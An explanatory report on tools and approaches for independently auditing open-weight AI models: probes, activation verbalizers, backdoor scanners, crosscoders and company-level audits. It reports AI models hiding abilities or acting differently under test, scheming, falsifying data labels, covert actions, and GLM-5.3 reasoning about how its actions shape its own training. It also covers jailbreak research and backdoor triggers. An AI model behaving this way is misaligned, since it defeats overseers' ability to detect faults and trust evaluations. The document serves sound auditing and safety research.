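# Universal third-party auditing tools for open-weight AI models

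## What open-weight models are and how outsiders can check them

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download and run it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their leading models on their own servers, so outsiders can only send in text and read the replies. A researcher who has the parameters can also examine the model's internal calculations as it runs, change them, retrain the model, or compare its parameters one by one with those of another model. Tools for this kind of inspection exist, but many work only on the model they were built for. A universal auditing tool would work on many models, and people with no tie to the developer could use it.

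### Weights, layers and activations

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists from the old ones, mostly by multiplying and adding. The multipliers are the weights, also called parameters. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The model uses the last layer's numbers to compute a probability for every possible next token.

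Suppose a toy model starts with the numbers (2, 1) for the token "river" and (0, 3) for the token "loan". One layer computes its first output as 1 × the first number − 1 × the second, and its second output as 0.5 × the first number + 2 × the second. It then replaces any negative result with zero. The layer produces (1, 3) for "river" and (0, 6) for "loan", because the first result for "loan", −3, becomes zero. These pairs are the activations at that layer. The layer used the same four weights (1, −1, 0.5 and 2) both times, but the activations changed with the text. In a real model, an activation usually has thousands of numbers, and the layers also mix in information from earlier tokens, so "bank" gets a different activation after "river" than after "loan".

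Training, not a person, determined what the two numbers mean. A model from a different training run could represent the same information with a different combination of numbers, or with a longer list. This variation causes much of the difficulty with shared tools.

### What a release contains and what it leaves out

In early November 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI put the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where anyone may download them. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them in any one step. The release page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has the files, a descriptive document (a "model card"), instructions for loading the model with common software, and the company's own licence. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena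 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) puts the files at about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, or 1.4 terabytes after compression to half a byte. Few people can run a model of this size, and it is nearly impossible to do so on a single machine with consumer graphics cards.

Releases typically leave out the training data, some or all of the training code, the earlier checkpoints (snapshots of the weights from partway through training) and the developer's own test records. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the description of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Some developers release more. Mozilla's chief technology officer points to a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code, and the research institute Ai2 (2026) publishes training data and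 models with multiple checkpoints.

Outsiders can confirm less about a model when its developer releases the weights but not the training data. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot said it cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. Someone with the weights and enough hardware can measure how well the model hacks, and can retrain it a little to see how easily the skill comes back. But nobody outside the company can check what it removed without the training data.

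A release is also permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluation found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. An audit finding about an open-weight model stays relevant because the file stays the same, whereas a company can change a closed model after the audit. However, a fault discovered late remains in circulation. People also modify the models they download and pass them on, and Casper and colleagues warn that a single participant in such a long supply chain can add a harmful behaviour.

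### How many models there are, and who uses them

By late 2026 Hugging Face held more than 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report. On some benchmarks, the leading open models matched the best closed models' scores two to five months later. The gap was much wider on a test of scientific work, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and most of the open models in the comparison scored below 10%.

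Most of the 3 million are derivatives, which people make by fine-tuning (training a released model further), compressing or merging existing models. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 170,000 derivatives by Hugging Face's count. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported in August that Alibaba's own count was already above 300,000, so the two organisations are presumably counting different things. Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, put the growth at roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. At that rate, an auditor would have to finish a model about every seven minutes, around the clock, to keep up with Qwen alone.

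Use is far more concentrated. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), 1.5% of the site's model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads in the first seven months of 2026, and 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. That 1.5% is about 44,000 models, which is still a lot to check but far fewer than 3 million. Among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters make up 83% of all-time downloads, and those with over 100 billion make up just 1%. So the most downloaded models are mostly not the ones with the most worrying abilities.

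Download counts are a rough guide to a model's influence, since an automated system may fetch the same small model repeatedly, while one download of a large model can serve many customers. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten busiest models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights. Mozilla also surveyed developers with the research firm SlashData and found that 79% used open models and 18% named difficulty in evaluating or comparing models as a challenge.

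### Third-party audits and levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific requirements, meant to identify risks and improve transparency. In a third-party audit, the evaluators neither built the model nor answer to its developer. A developer's own testing can go deeper because the company has all the records, but the company also decides what to publish. A user who spends an afternoon putting their own questions to a model learns only whether it suits their work, and has no fixed standard or written method that another person could repeat.

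How much an auditor can learn depends on their access to the model. The access levels below follow the scheme of Casper and colleagues, with a last column showing what an open-weight release gives everyone.

| Level of access | What the auditor has | What it allows | Does an open-weight release grant it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only (black-box) | The ability to send text and read the reply | Test questions, hand-written attacks | Yes |
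| Partial internals (grey-box) | Some inner numbers, such as the probabilities of next tokens | Attacks that use those numbers as a guide | Yes |
| Full weights (white-box) | Weights, activations and the ability to retrain | Reading and changing activations, fine-tuning, stronger automated attacks | Yes, given the hardware |
| Company and training run (outside-the-box) | Data, code, documentation, internal test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a decision | Only what the developer publishes |

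Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which auditors may run any procedure on a model but cannot copy its weights. A company with a closed model could admit auditors on those terms, but auditors of an open-weight model can begin without negotiating access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* gives a reason why full access matters especially for open-weight models. People can modify these models, and testing inputs and outputs does not allow auditors to assess what happens after they do.

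Casper and colleagues cite earlier work by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and co-authors, who listed five general limitations of audits: scope, independence, level of access, professionalism, and public disclosure of methods and results. Publishing a model's weights greatly improves access but does little for the other four. An audit of the downloaded weights also does not cover the filters and standing instructions that a company may add when it offers the model through its own app.

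### What an audit might look for

A model with a hidden loyalty favours a particular company, person or state while appearing neutral. Censorship is a related fault, in which the model refuses to discuss certain subjects or gives a slanted account of them. It is often easier to notice, and an auditor who thinks to ask about a censored subject will probably see it.

Backdoors and concealed abilities are harder to detect, because the model can behave normally throughout an ordinary test. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase or a date, which a tester is unlikely to type by chance. A concealed ability is a skill the model has but doesn't show. Training may have suppressed the skill without removing it, or the model may underperform when the input looks like a test.

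In all of these cases, the weights are evidence about the model but only weak evidence about anyone's intentions. The mix of text in the training data can produce a slant that nobody planned, and an auditor would usually need the company's records to distinguish it from a deliberate one.

### Kinds of internal tool

A *probe* is a small formula for detecting one thing in an activation. In the toy model, a probe could subtract four times the first number from the second. "River", at (1, 3), scores −1 and "loan", at (0, 6), scores 6, so a positive score could indicate money. Researchers find the multipliers from labelled examples, so they must know beforehand what they are looking for.

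A *sparse autoencoder*, which needs no such target, is a network that breaks an activation into a few active features from a large learned dictionary. For example, it might represent the activation for "loan" as six units of one feature and nothing else. A person or another AI model then has to work out what the feature stands for, usually by looking at the texts that activate it.

A *verbalizer* is a language model trained to describe activations in plain text. Given the activations (0, 6), it might write "borrowing money". Such text is the easiest kind of output for a non-specialist to read, though a fluent description can still be false.

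*Comparing two models* works well for derivatives, because the original is often available too. The auditor runs the same text through both models and sees where the activations differ, or subtracts one set of weights from the other. If the activations for "loan" are (0, 6) in the original and (2, 6) in the derivative, the later training changed something that affects the first number.

A *backdoor scanner* looks for signs of a trigger without knowing the trigger in advance. Some scanners search for inputs that abruptly change the output, and others look for unusual patterns in the weights or activations. The result is often a verdict of flagged or clean. The detection rate (the share of faulty models flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of clean models flagged) measure how good these verdicts are.

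### Three meanings of "universal"

People use "universal" for tools that differ a great deal in how much work a new model requires.

Sometimes only the method is universal. The probe above, with its multipliers of −4 and 1, would give meaningless scores on a model that arranges its numbers differently, but the same method still works for making a new probe. Someone has to collect activations from the new model, train the new probe on them and check its accuracy.

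A tool can also combine a large trained part that is shared across models with a small adapter made for each model. The adapter converts the model's activations into a form that the shared part can read. This should take less training than starting again for each model, but a poor adapter could introduce errors by garbling activations that the shared part would otherwise read well.

In the most demanding sense of "universal", one trained tool works on a new model with no further training. Behavioural tests already come close to this, because nearly every language model takes in text and gives out text. It is much harder for a tool that reads a model's activations, because these differ between models in both length and meaning. Such a tool is more likely to transfer between a model and its derivatives, which start from the same weights and often stay near them. Of these arrangements, only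 a tool that needs no further training would help a user who has downloaded a model and cannot train anything.

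## Three views on how to check open-weight models

Building a tool that can inspect the internals of many models would take money and scarce expertise, and people who work on AI auditing disagree about whether to use them that way. Some want such tools to be shared as public infrastructure. Others would test a model's behaviour first and use readings of its activations as a supplement. A third group would audit the company and the training run, because a released model file leaves out much of the information about how the model was made.

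Some people belong to more than one camp. Stephen Casper, who led a 2024 paper arguing that auditors need access to a model's internals, also helped write a 2026 proposal for auditing companies. So did Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a lab that builds tools for examining model internals. They and their colleagues mostly disagree about what to do first and how much to trust the result.

### Shared internal tools as public infrastructure

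The case for shared tools starts with access. Casper and colleagues wrote mainly about closed models, and part of their paper discusses how to give auditors deeper access without leaks, for example through secure research rooms on company premises or confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. Auditors don't need these arrangements to examine weights that have been openly released.

The next premise is that behavioural tests cover very few of a model's possible inputs. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a backdoor that responds to three particular tokens in a row. There are a million billion three-token sequences, so a tester who tried a billion different ones would have a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the trigger. Real testers have to rely on rules of thumb about which inputs matter, and Casper and colleagues point out that this has proved unreliable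 for backdoors, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and other failures outside the usual test sets. The results also depend on who wrote the questions, because a developer that knows them can train the model to answer them well and leave the underlying flaw in place.

Auditors with the weights can instead calculate how each small change to the input would shift the output and use this to search for failures, which is often much more efficient than trial and error. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using an open model's weights, then tried them on the closed models. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people can find jailbreaks only by trying them, but that looking inside the model might let developers block all of them systematically.

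Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user, to illustrate what internal evidence can add. An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats conservatives and liberals differently can run many test conversations, but a clean result shows only that the problem didn't appear in those conversations. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can train a classifier to tell which users have revealed themselves as conservative. If no classifier can do it, the model probably doesn't represent that information and so can't act on it. That would be stronger evidence, but auditors would seldom get it, because a model that can follow a conversation will usually represent what the user said about their politics. The auditor then still has to find out whether the model uses that information. Casper and colleagues themselves call these methods imperfect.

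Sharing a tool should also lower its average cost per model, because the cost of building it is spread over more models. A hypothetical $10 million tool used on a thousand models would cost $10,000 per model. But if an expert also had to spend $50,000 worth of time fitting it to each model, the average would be $60,000, and sharing it more widely could never bring that below $50,000. Sharing therefore saves much more if one trained tool works unchanged on new models than if only the method carries over. Transluce wrote in its founding letter that current methods depend heavily on manual work by researchers, and proposed training AI agents to do the interpreting.

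A reader of the letter described using one such tool, Transluce's interface, to investigate a wrong answer from Llama, Meta's open-weight model. When the reader asked how many r's there are in "berry", Llama answered zero. The interface grouped the most active neurons (single numbers within the activations), and some groups related to currency and Indian cities, which suggested that the model may have processed "rs" as an abbreviation for rupees. The reader suppressed those neurons, and Llama answered two. One corrected answer doesn't prove the explanation, but the reader could test it without Meta's help or building a tool.

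The last premise is that auditing should be independent. Transluce's founders argue that companies can't be the main judges of their own systems' safety because they have commercial interests, and that outsiders should be able to inspect and correct the auditing tools as well as the models. They planned to publish their tools, apply them first to open-weight models so that anyone could check the analyses, and then take them to AI companies and governments.

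Another reader of the letter objected that a developer can run a public tool on its own model in private, adjust the model, and repeat until the tool finds nothing. An evaluator who offers a test as a service at least knows how many attempts each company has made. Transluce wants openness for the sake of trust, but it could make a tool's clean results less trustworthy. Public behavioural tests have the same weakness, so this is no reason to prefer them.

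### Behaviour first, internals as a supplement

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models, used to believe that such work was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) explains why he changed his mind. He thinks people who argue that testers must look inside a model hold behavioural tests to a standard that internal tools don't meet either. He still finds their argument appealing, because a deceptive AI can say whatever its testers want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder.

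Nanda's reasons are that the tools introduce errors of their own and that auditors usually have no independent record of what a model is computing to check the readings against. It is especially hard to prove that a mechanism is absent. Nanda asks how an auditor who looks for a mechanism that produces deception and finds none would know they hadn't missed it, and whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99%. In the comments on the essay, one reader suggested running only the part of the model that researchers understood. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model that researchers have tried to explain.

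Nanda was writing mainly about deception in AI systems far more capable than people, and he doubted that any current method would be highly reliable for such systems. His objections apply less directly to checking a present-day open-weight model for a fault such as a backdoor. Researchers can plant a backdoor themselves and see whether a tool finds it. AuditBench, a test collection, uses this approach with other hidden behaviours. Such tests supply some of the missing ground truth, at least for faults that resemble the planted ones.

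He wants to keep internal tools as one layer among several, partly because their mistakes may differ from those of behavioural tests. Suppose, as an invented example, that a behavioural test misses 30% of faulty models and an internal tool misses 50%. If the misses are independent, the two together miss 15%. If the tool fails on every model that the behavioural test missed, they still miss 30%. Using both also adds false alarms. Two independent checks that each flag 5% of clean models will together flag nearly 10%.

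In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that his team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models and turned to work it could test on today's models. He cited a case at Anthropic in which pushing a model's activations in one direction worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

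The second argument for behavioural testing is that it can involve much more than asking a list of questions. Nanda suggests having a second model read the audited model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), or editing that reasoning so that the model "concludes" it isn't in a test. Testers could also question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies, retrain the model to be more forthcoming, or set up a situation that tempts it to misbehave. Some of these methods need more access than an ordinary customer of a closed model has, but anyone with the weights can use them all. Open release therefore strengthens behavioural testing too, which supporters of internal tools sometimes leave out when they compare the two.

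Government evaluators mostly test behaviour. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in July, about three weeks after the Beijing company Z.ai released the model. CAISI's staff downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own servers, so they could have read its activations, but every result in the report comes from the model's behaviour. They gave it tasks in mathematics, science, software and hacking, tried to hijack it through planted emails and calendar entries, and counted how often it refused harmful requests. They concluded that its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model about six months older. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also used tasks to measure GLM-5.2's hacking skills, and put it four to seven months behind the leading closed models. The two bodies also tested an earlier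 Kimi model together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as still due for release.

None of these reports argues that behavioural tests should come first on principle, and limited time and staff may partly explain the choice. But the method suits questions such as whether a model can write a working exploit. A government can ask the model to write one, and it's hard to see how reading its activations would answer the question as directly. Behavioural evidence is also easier to show to other people. One reader of Nanda's essay doubted that anyone could convince others that an AI was deceptive without catching it in the act.

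In the same CAISI report, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits step by step. CAISI tested the model only with its refusal training intact, but people who download an open-weight model can remove that training, so CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Supporters of internal access have a different objection, that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In September, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported in *A Science of Scheming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41–51% of Astra's samples included a remark that it might be in an evaluation, and Apollo had only three days to test the model. Apollo concluded that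 the low rate was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and the auditing organisation AVERI, concludes that evaluators need access to activations. One piece of evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Mythos Preview. The model mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, while probes and a verbalizer found unspoken signs of test awareness in 6.5%. The higher figure depends on those tools being right, so it will not fully persuade someone who doubts them.

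An experiment on OpenAI's o3 avoids that circularity because it measured what the model did. When researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's written reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research presents this as a reason for deeper access, because outsiders usually can't edit a closed model's reasoning. For an open-weight model, the result supports Nanda's side equally well, because the auditors didn't need to read activations to find a problem that ordinary tests had understated.

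### Auditing the developer and the training run

The first two approaches examine the model itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think it is most important to examine the company as a whole. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part they examined but draws the wrong conclusion about the overall risk. An auditor might clear a company's best-known model while a riskier one runs internally. A model might behave well in testing but differently once its operator gives it new tools. Components that are safe separately can do harm together. A company can also protect its public app well while leaving its training systems open to theft.

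Some audits rule out fewer of these errors than others, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that take skill to bring out, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
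| 2, moderate | Months; some model internals, company documents, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; all weights and training data, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
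| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors largely take the company's word at the first level, while at the fourth they assume, as arms-control inspectors do, that it may be trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

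This scale doesn't suit open-weight models well. Anyone who downloads such a model has the kind of access to it that Brundage and colleagues reserve for the third level, but may know less about the company than a first-level auditor, who can interview key staff. Brundage and colleagues say they designed the framework for closed models and that only part of it applies to open ones. The theft of weights hardly matters once the company has published them. Some questions about the company still matter to the person downloading the model, such as what data the company trained it on and what it found in testing before deciding to release it.

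Training data is probably the clearest example of what company records can add to an audit. Casper and colleagues, who wanted access to those records as well as to weights, cite audits that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content in widely used training datasets. Earlier users of the datasets had overlooked it. An auditor with only the finished model could not have traced a fault to that content.

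Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes a narrower case about scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers don't want while hiding its intentions or abilities. A scheming model can escape detection in its final form only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other circumstances. Apollo thinks a model might show signs of scheming partway through training that are no longer visible by release, in which case an auditor would have to examine earlier snapshots. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this, but thinks the possibility alone justifies examining them.

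Apollo Research divides these assessments into three kinds. In *checkpoint evaluations*, auditors test snapshots of the model from different points in training. *Data inspections* cover the example texts, practice tasks and reward signals that shaped the model, along with its attempts at the tasks. *Process reviews* cover the developer's decisions. For example, staff might notice alarming passages in a model's written reasoning and respond by training it on nicer-looking examples. Doing this once may be sensible, but Apollo argues that the effect of doing it twenty times is hard to distinguish from training the model to keep its reasoning looking clean. The finished weights don't record those decisions, so only the developer can tell an auditor how often this happened.

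A recent finding about GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that CAISI tested, shows what this would add. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model sometimes reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions might change it or later models through training. In the reported cases, it seemed to be protecting what it took to be the developer's goals. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them by behaving well during training. Højmark and Newman noticed the pattern while reading transcripts from ordinary behavioural tests. Their best guess is that it grew out of attempts to work out what training rewarded, and they say that researchers need to study it over the course of training. Outsiders can't do that from the released file, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai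 did not disclose the training data specific to the model. Højmark and Newman could only urge developers who find such reasoning during training to say so publicly.

Some practical experience supports looking at companies. After a project that assessed risk with unusually deep access, METR judged in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that, for risks from misaligned AI, periodic assessments of a whole company were much more promising than the usual assessment of a single model at its public release. METR, like Apollo, mostly works with companies that agree to give it access.

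### When the developer won't cooperate

The weakest point of this approach for open-weight models is its reliance on the developer's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues borrow a rule from financial auditing that an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. They also hope that government purchasing rules and insurers will reward companies that submit to audits. These measures work on a company that needs the auditor's approval, but a developer that gives its model away may not need it, particularly if it is in another country and its users neither pay it nor ask for a certificate. An unfavourable conclusion could still lead a bank or ministry to avoid the model, but it wouldn't identify what is wrong with the model or remove the copies that people already have.

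Apollo does not expect regulation to make training-run assessments compulsory in time, so it looks for requests that developers might accept. An evaluator could send a fixed set of tests for the developer to run on its own snapshots, or the two could start with an old training run whose secrets have lost most of their value. Both options depend on a willing developer, and a developer that runs the tests itself could leave out bad results. A few institutes, such as Ai2, publish training data and intermediate snapshots along with their models, so outsiders can assess those without asking anyone, though the developers with the most to hide are unlikely to do the same.

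Company audits are also hard to scale. About 44,000 repositories on Hugging Face account for nearly all downloads, and a first-level audit of each would cost over $13 billion in total, even at the lowest price in Brundage and colleagues' range. Their proposal covers only the most capable systems and leaves out companies that merely build on other people's models. Someone who downloads a derivative from an unknown uploader can therefore expect little from company audits, however well they work for the original model. Shared tools and automated behavioural tests are the only candidates for checking so many models.

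Supporters of company audits can fairly answer that they never meant audits to replace the other methods. The second assurance level already has auditors use model internals to look for deliberate underperformance, and the third calls for extensive study of how the models work inside. A company audit at those levels therefore depends on the quality of the tools available for examining model internals. Tool builders also need company records to explain why a model behaves as it does.

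### The factual questions that divide them

Much of this disagreement would shrink if people knew the answers to a handful of factual questions:

- How much work does a shared tool need before it can read a new model? If the answer is fresh training and expert attention every time, most of the promised saving disappears.
- Are the tools' readings true, and can anyone check them on a model whose faults nobody knows in advance?
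- Do internal tools find faults that good behavioural testing misses? A fair comparison would let the behavioural testers use the weights as well, to retrain the model or edit its reasoning.
- How often does a tool flag a clean model? A false positive rate that is tolerable for one careful investigation could be useless for screening thousands of models.
- What have outside auditors found so far, and how much of it did they find only because a developer cooperated?
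- When a model passes an audit, what do buyers and users think has been ruled out?

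## Can one tool read many models?

Researchers have built a verbalizer that reads several families of open-weight models, but they have to retrain part of it for each model and layer. Moving a tool from a model to its fine-tuned copies is much easier and sometimes takes no training. This matters because most models on Hugging Face are derivatives.

### One oracle for each model

In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained verbalizers, or "oracles", to answer plain-language questions about activations. They trained a separate oracle for each of four models: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Anthropic's closed Claude Haiku 3.5.

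An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. Suppose an auditor saves three activations from layer 18 while the audited model processes a film review. The auditor then gives the oracle a prompt with three placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the review is positive. At an early layer of the oracle, the software adds one saved activation at each placeholder, after scaling it to match the numbers already there:

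new activation = h + |h| × v / |v|

In this formula, h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the saved activation, and the bars mean magnitude (the square root of the sum of the squared components). If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 6), the magnitude of h is 5, so the software scales v to (0, 5) and adds it to h to get (3, 9).

The addition only works if both lists have the same number of entries, which a copy guarantees. Starting from a copy may also improve the answers. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models explained their own internal computations better than a different model could.

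Each oracle's training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others required the oracle to give the words just before or after the saved activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that is $30 and $270, so computing costs alone would not be a great obstacle to making a separate oracle for every important small model. They are a bigger obstacle for the largest models, because an oracle is as big as the model it reads. An auditor of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to fine-tune and run an oracle with 2.8 trillion parameters.

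### A shared decoder with an adapter for each model

A small verbalizer that could read large models would avoid that problem. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes one, developed at the New Jersey Institute of Technology and other institutions. It works as follows:

1. The auditor runs a text through the audited model and saves the activation at one layer and one position.
2. An adapter converts this activation into a series of "soft tokens". These are lists of numbers in the format that a second model, the decoder, uses for words, but they need not match any real word.
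3. The software puts the soft tokens in front of a question, such as "What was this person's profession?"
4. The decoder writes an answer without seeing the original text.

In most of the experiments the decoder was Qwen3-4B. The standard adapter has about 241 million parameters, or roughly 6% of the decoder's size.

In the first of two training stages, the decoder's weights stay fixed while the adapter learns to pass on the text. If the text starts "Marie Curie was a physicist" and the activation comes from "physicist", the decoder should be able to write out all five words from the soft tokens. Training minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the decoder gives to each correct token. When p is 0.9, −log p is about 0.1, and when p is 0.1, it is 2.3. The team used about 469,000 short texts.

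The second stage continues training the adapter, along with a small set of extra weights in the decoder, on about 950,000 questions and answers. This teaches the decoder to answer questions instead of just repeating text.

After doing all this for one audited model, the team froze the decoder, including its extra weights, and trained only a new adapter for another model. This method, which they call adapter-only transfer, is the closest thing so far to a tool with one large shared part and a small separate part for each model.

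The table shows how well the answers matched reference answers on 1,500 test questions. ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording and BERTScore measures similarity in meaning. Higher scores are better on both.

| Audited model | What reads its activations | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Its own decoder, both training stages | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B decoder, both stages | 0.274 | 0.369 |
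| Llama-3.1-8B | Frozen Qwen3-4B decoder, new adapter only | 0.257 | 0.346 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | An activation oracle | 0.273 | 0.362 |
| Qwen3-4B | Its own decoder, both stages | 0.254 | 0.344 |
| Qwen3-4B | Its own decoder, frozen after training on Llama, new adapter only | 0.260 | 0.347 |
| Qwen3-4B | An activation oracle | 0.198 | 0.234 |

Switching from Llama's own decoder to Qwen's lowered the BERTScore by only 0.010, and freezing the decoder lowered it by another 0.023. Both losses are encouragingly small. With the same Qwen decoder, the BERTScore was 0.354 for Gemma-3-4B, 0.355 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.377 for Yi-1.5-34B, the largest audited model in the study, though these three results seem to come from training both stages for each model. One of the two tests of adapter-only transfer had Qwen3-4B reading its own activations, so only the Llama result shows a frozen decoder reading a model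 from a different family.

The scores are also low in absolute terms. The team had two other AI models compare samples of 50 answers per task with the source texts. On factual questions, 64–70% of the answers were at least roughly right about the topic, but only 24–30% were right about the details. For one-sentence summaries, the figures were 8–16% for the topic and 4–6% for the details. One source text reported that Syria had pulled security forces out of several places in Lebanon. The decoder wrote that Lebanese forces were entering a refugee camp to stop an influx of Palestinians. An auditor could correctly learn from this answer only that the text involved security forces in Lebanon.

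The answers depend on the activations, at least for facts. When the team removed the adapter's output, the trained decoder still did fairly well on classification questions, presumably because it had learned what typical answers look like, but it did much worse on factual questions and summaries.

The shared decoder also reduced computing time. Training a 12-billion-parameter model's own decoder took 33.6 GPU-hours per pass through the data, compared with 14.3 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen decoder. The team stored the large model's activations in advance, so that model didn't have to stay in memory during training. The saving could be much greater for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but the study didn't include one.

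Even a "universal" tool needs a lot of fitting, because each adapter works for only one layer of one model. An auditor who wanted to read six layers in each of twenty models would need 120 adapters. The texts were also at most 64 tokens long, or around 50 English words, while an AI agent's transcript can run to many thousands of tokens.

The biggest gap for auditing is that every test question was about the text the model had just processed, which an auditor already has. A hidden loyalty or a concealed ability might not appear in that text, and the study had no test models with planted behaviours. The first stage of training rewards the adapter for preserving the words of the text, so the adapter may well discard information about what the model is going to do with them, and these scores can't show whether it does.

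Some people have instead tried reusing an existing verbalizer. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes a volunteer's experiment that maps one model's activations into another model's format, then uses the second model's verbalizer on them. This requires a mapping for each pair of models, but no new verbalizer.

### Comparing two models from different families

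An auditor who knows one model well may only want to know how a new one differs. A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models. Researchers run the same text through both models, and the crosscoder is trained to reconstruct both sets of activations from a few active features. Each feature has a separate direction in each model, so the two models' activation vectors can have different lengths.

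Ordinary crosscoders mostly learn features that the two models share, because a feature that helps to rebuild both activations reduces the total error more. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, changed the design so that some features have to be exclusive. Their "dedicated feature crosscoder" has one dictionary for model A alone, one for model B alone and one for both. For each pair of activations, training minimises:

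loss = |a − a′|² + |b − b′|² + α × an auxiliary term

The real activations are a and b. The crosscoder builds a′ from A's own features and the shared ones, and b′ from B's own features and the shared ones. The auxiliary term has weight α.

For example, suppose a is (2, 6) and b is (3, 0, 3). A shared "money" feature could have the direction (0, 1) in model A and (0.5, 0, 0.5) in model B. At a strength of 6, it produces (0, 6) and (3, 0, 3), which matches b exactly but leaves a squared error of 4 for a. A feature exclusive to A, with the direction (1, 0) and a strength of 2, removes that error. The concept this feature represents is a candidate difference between the models.

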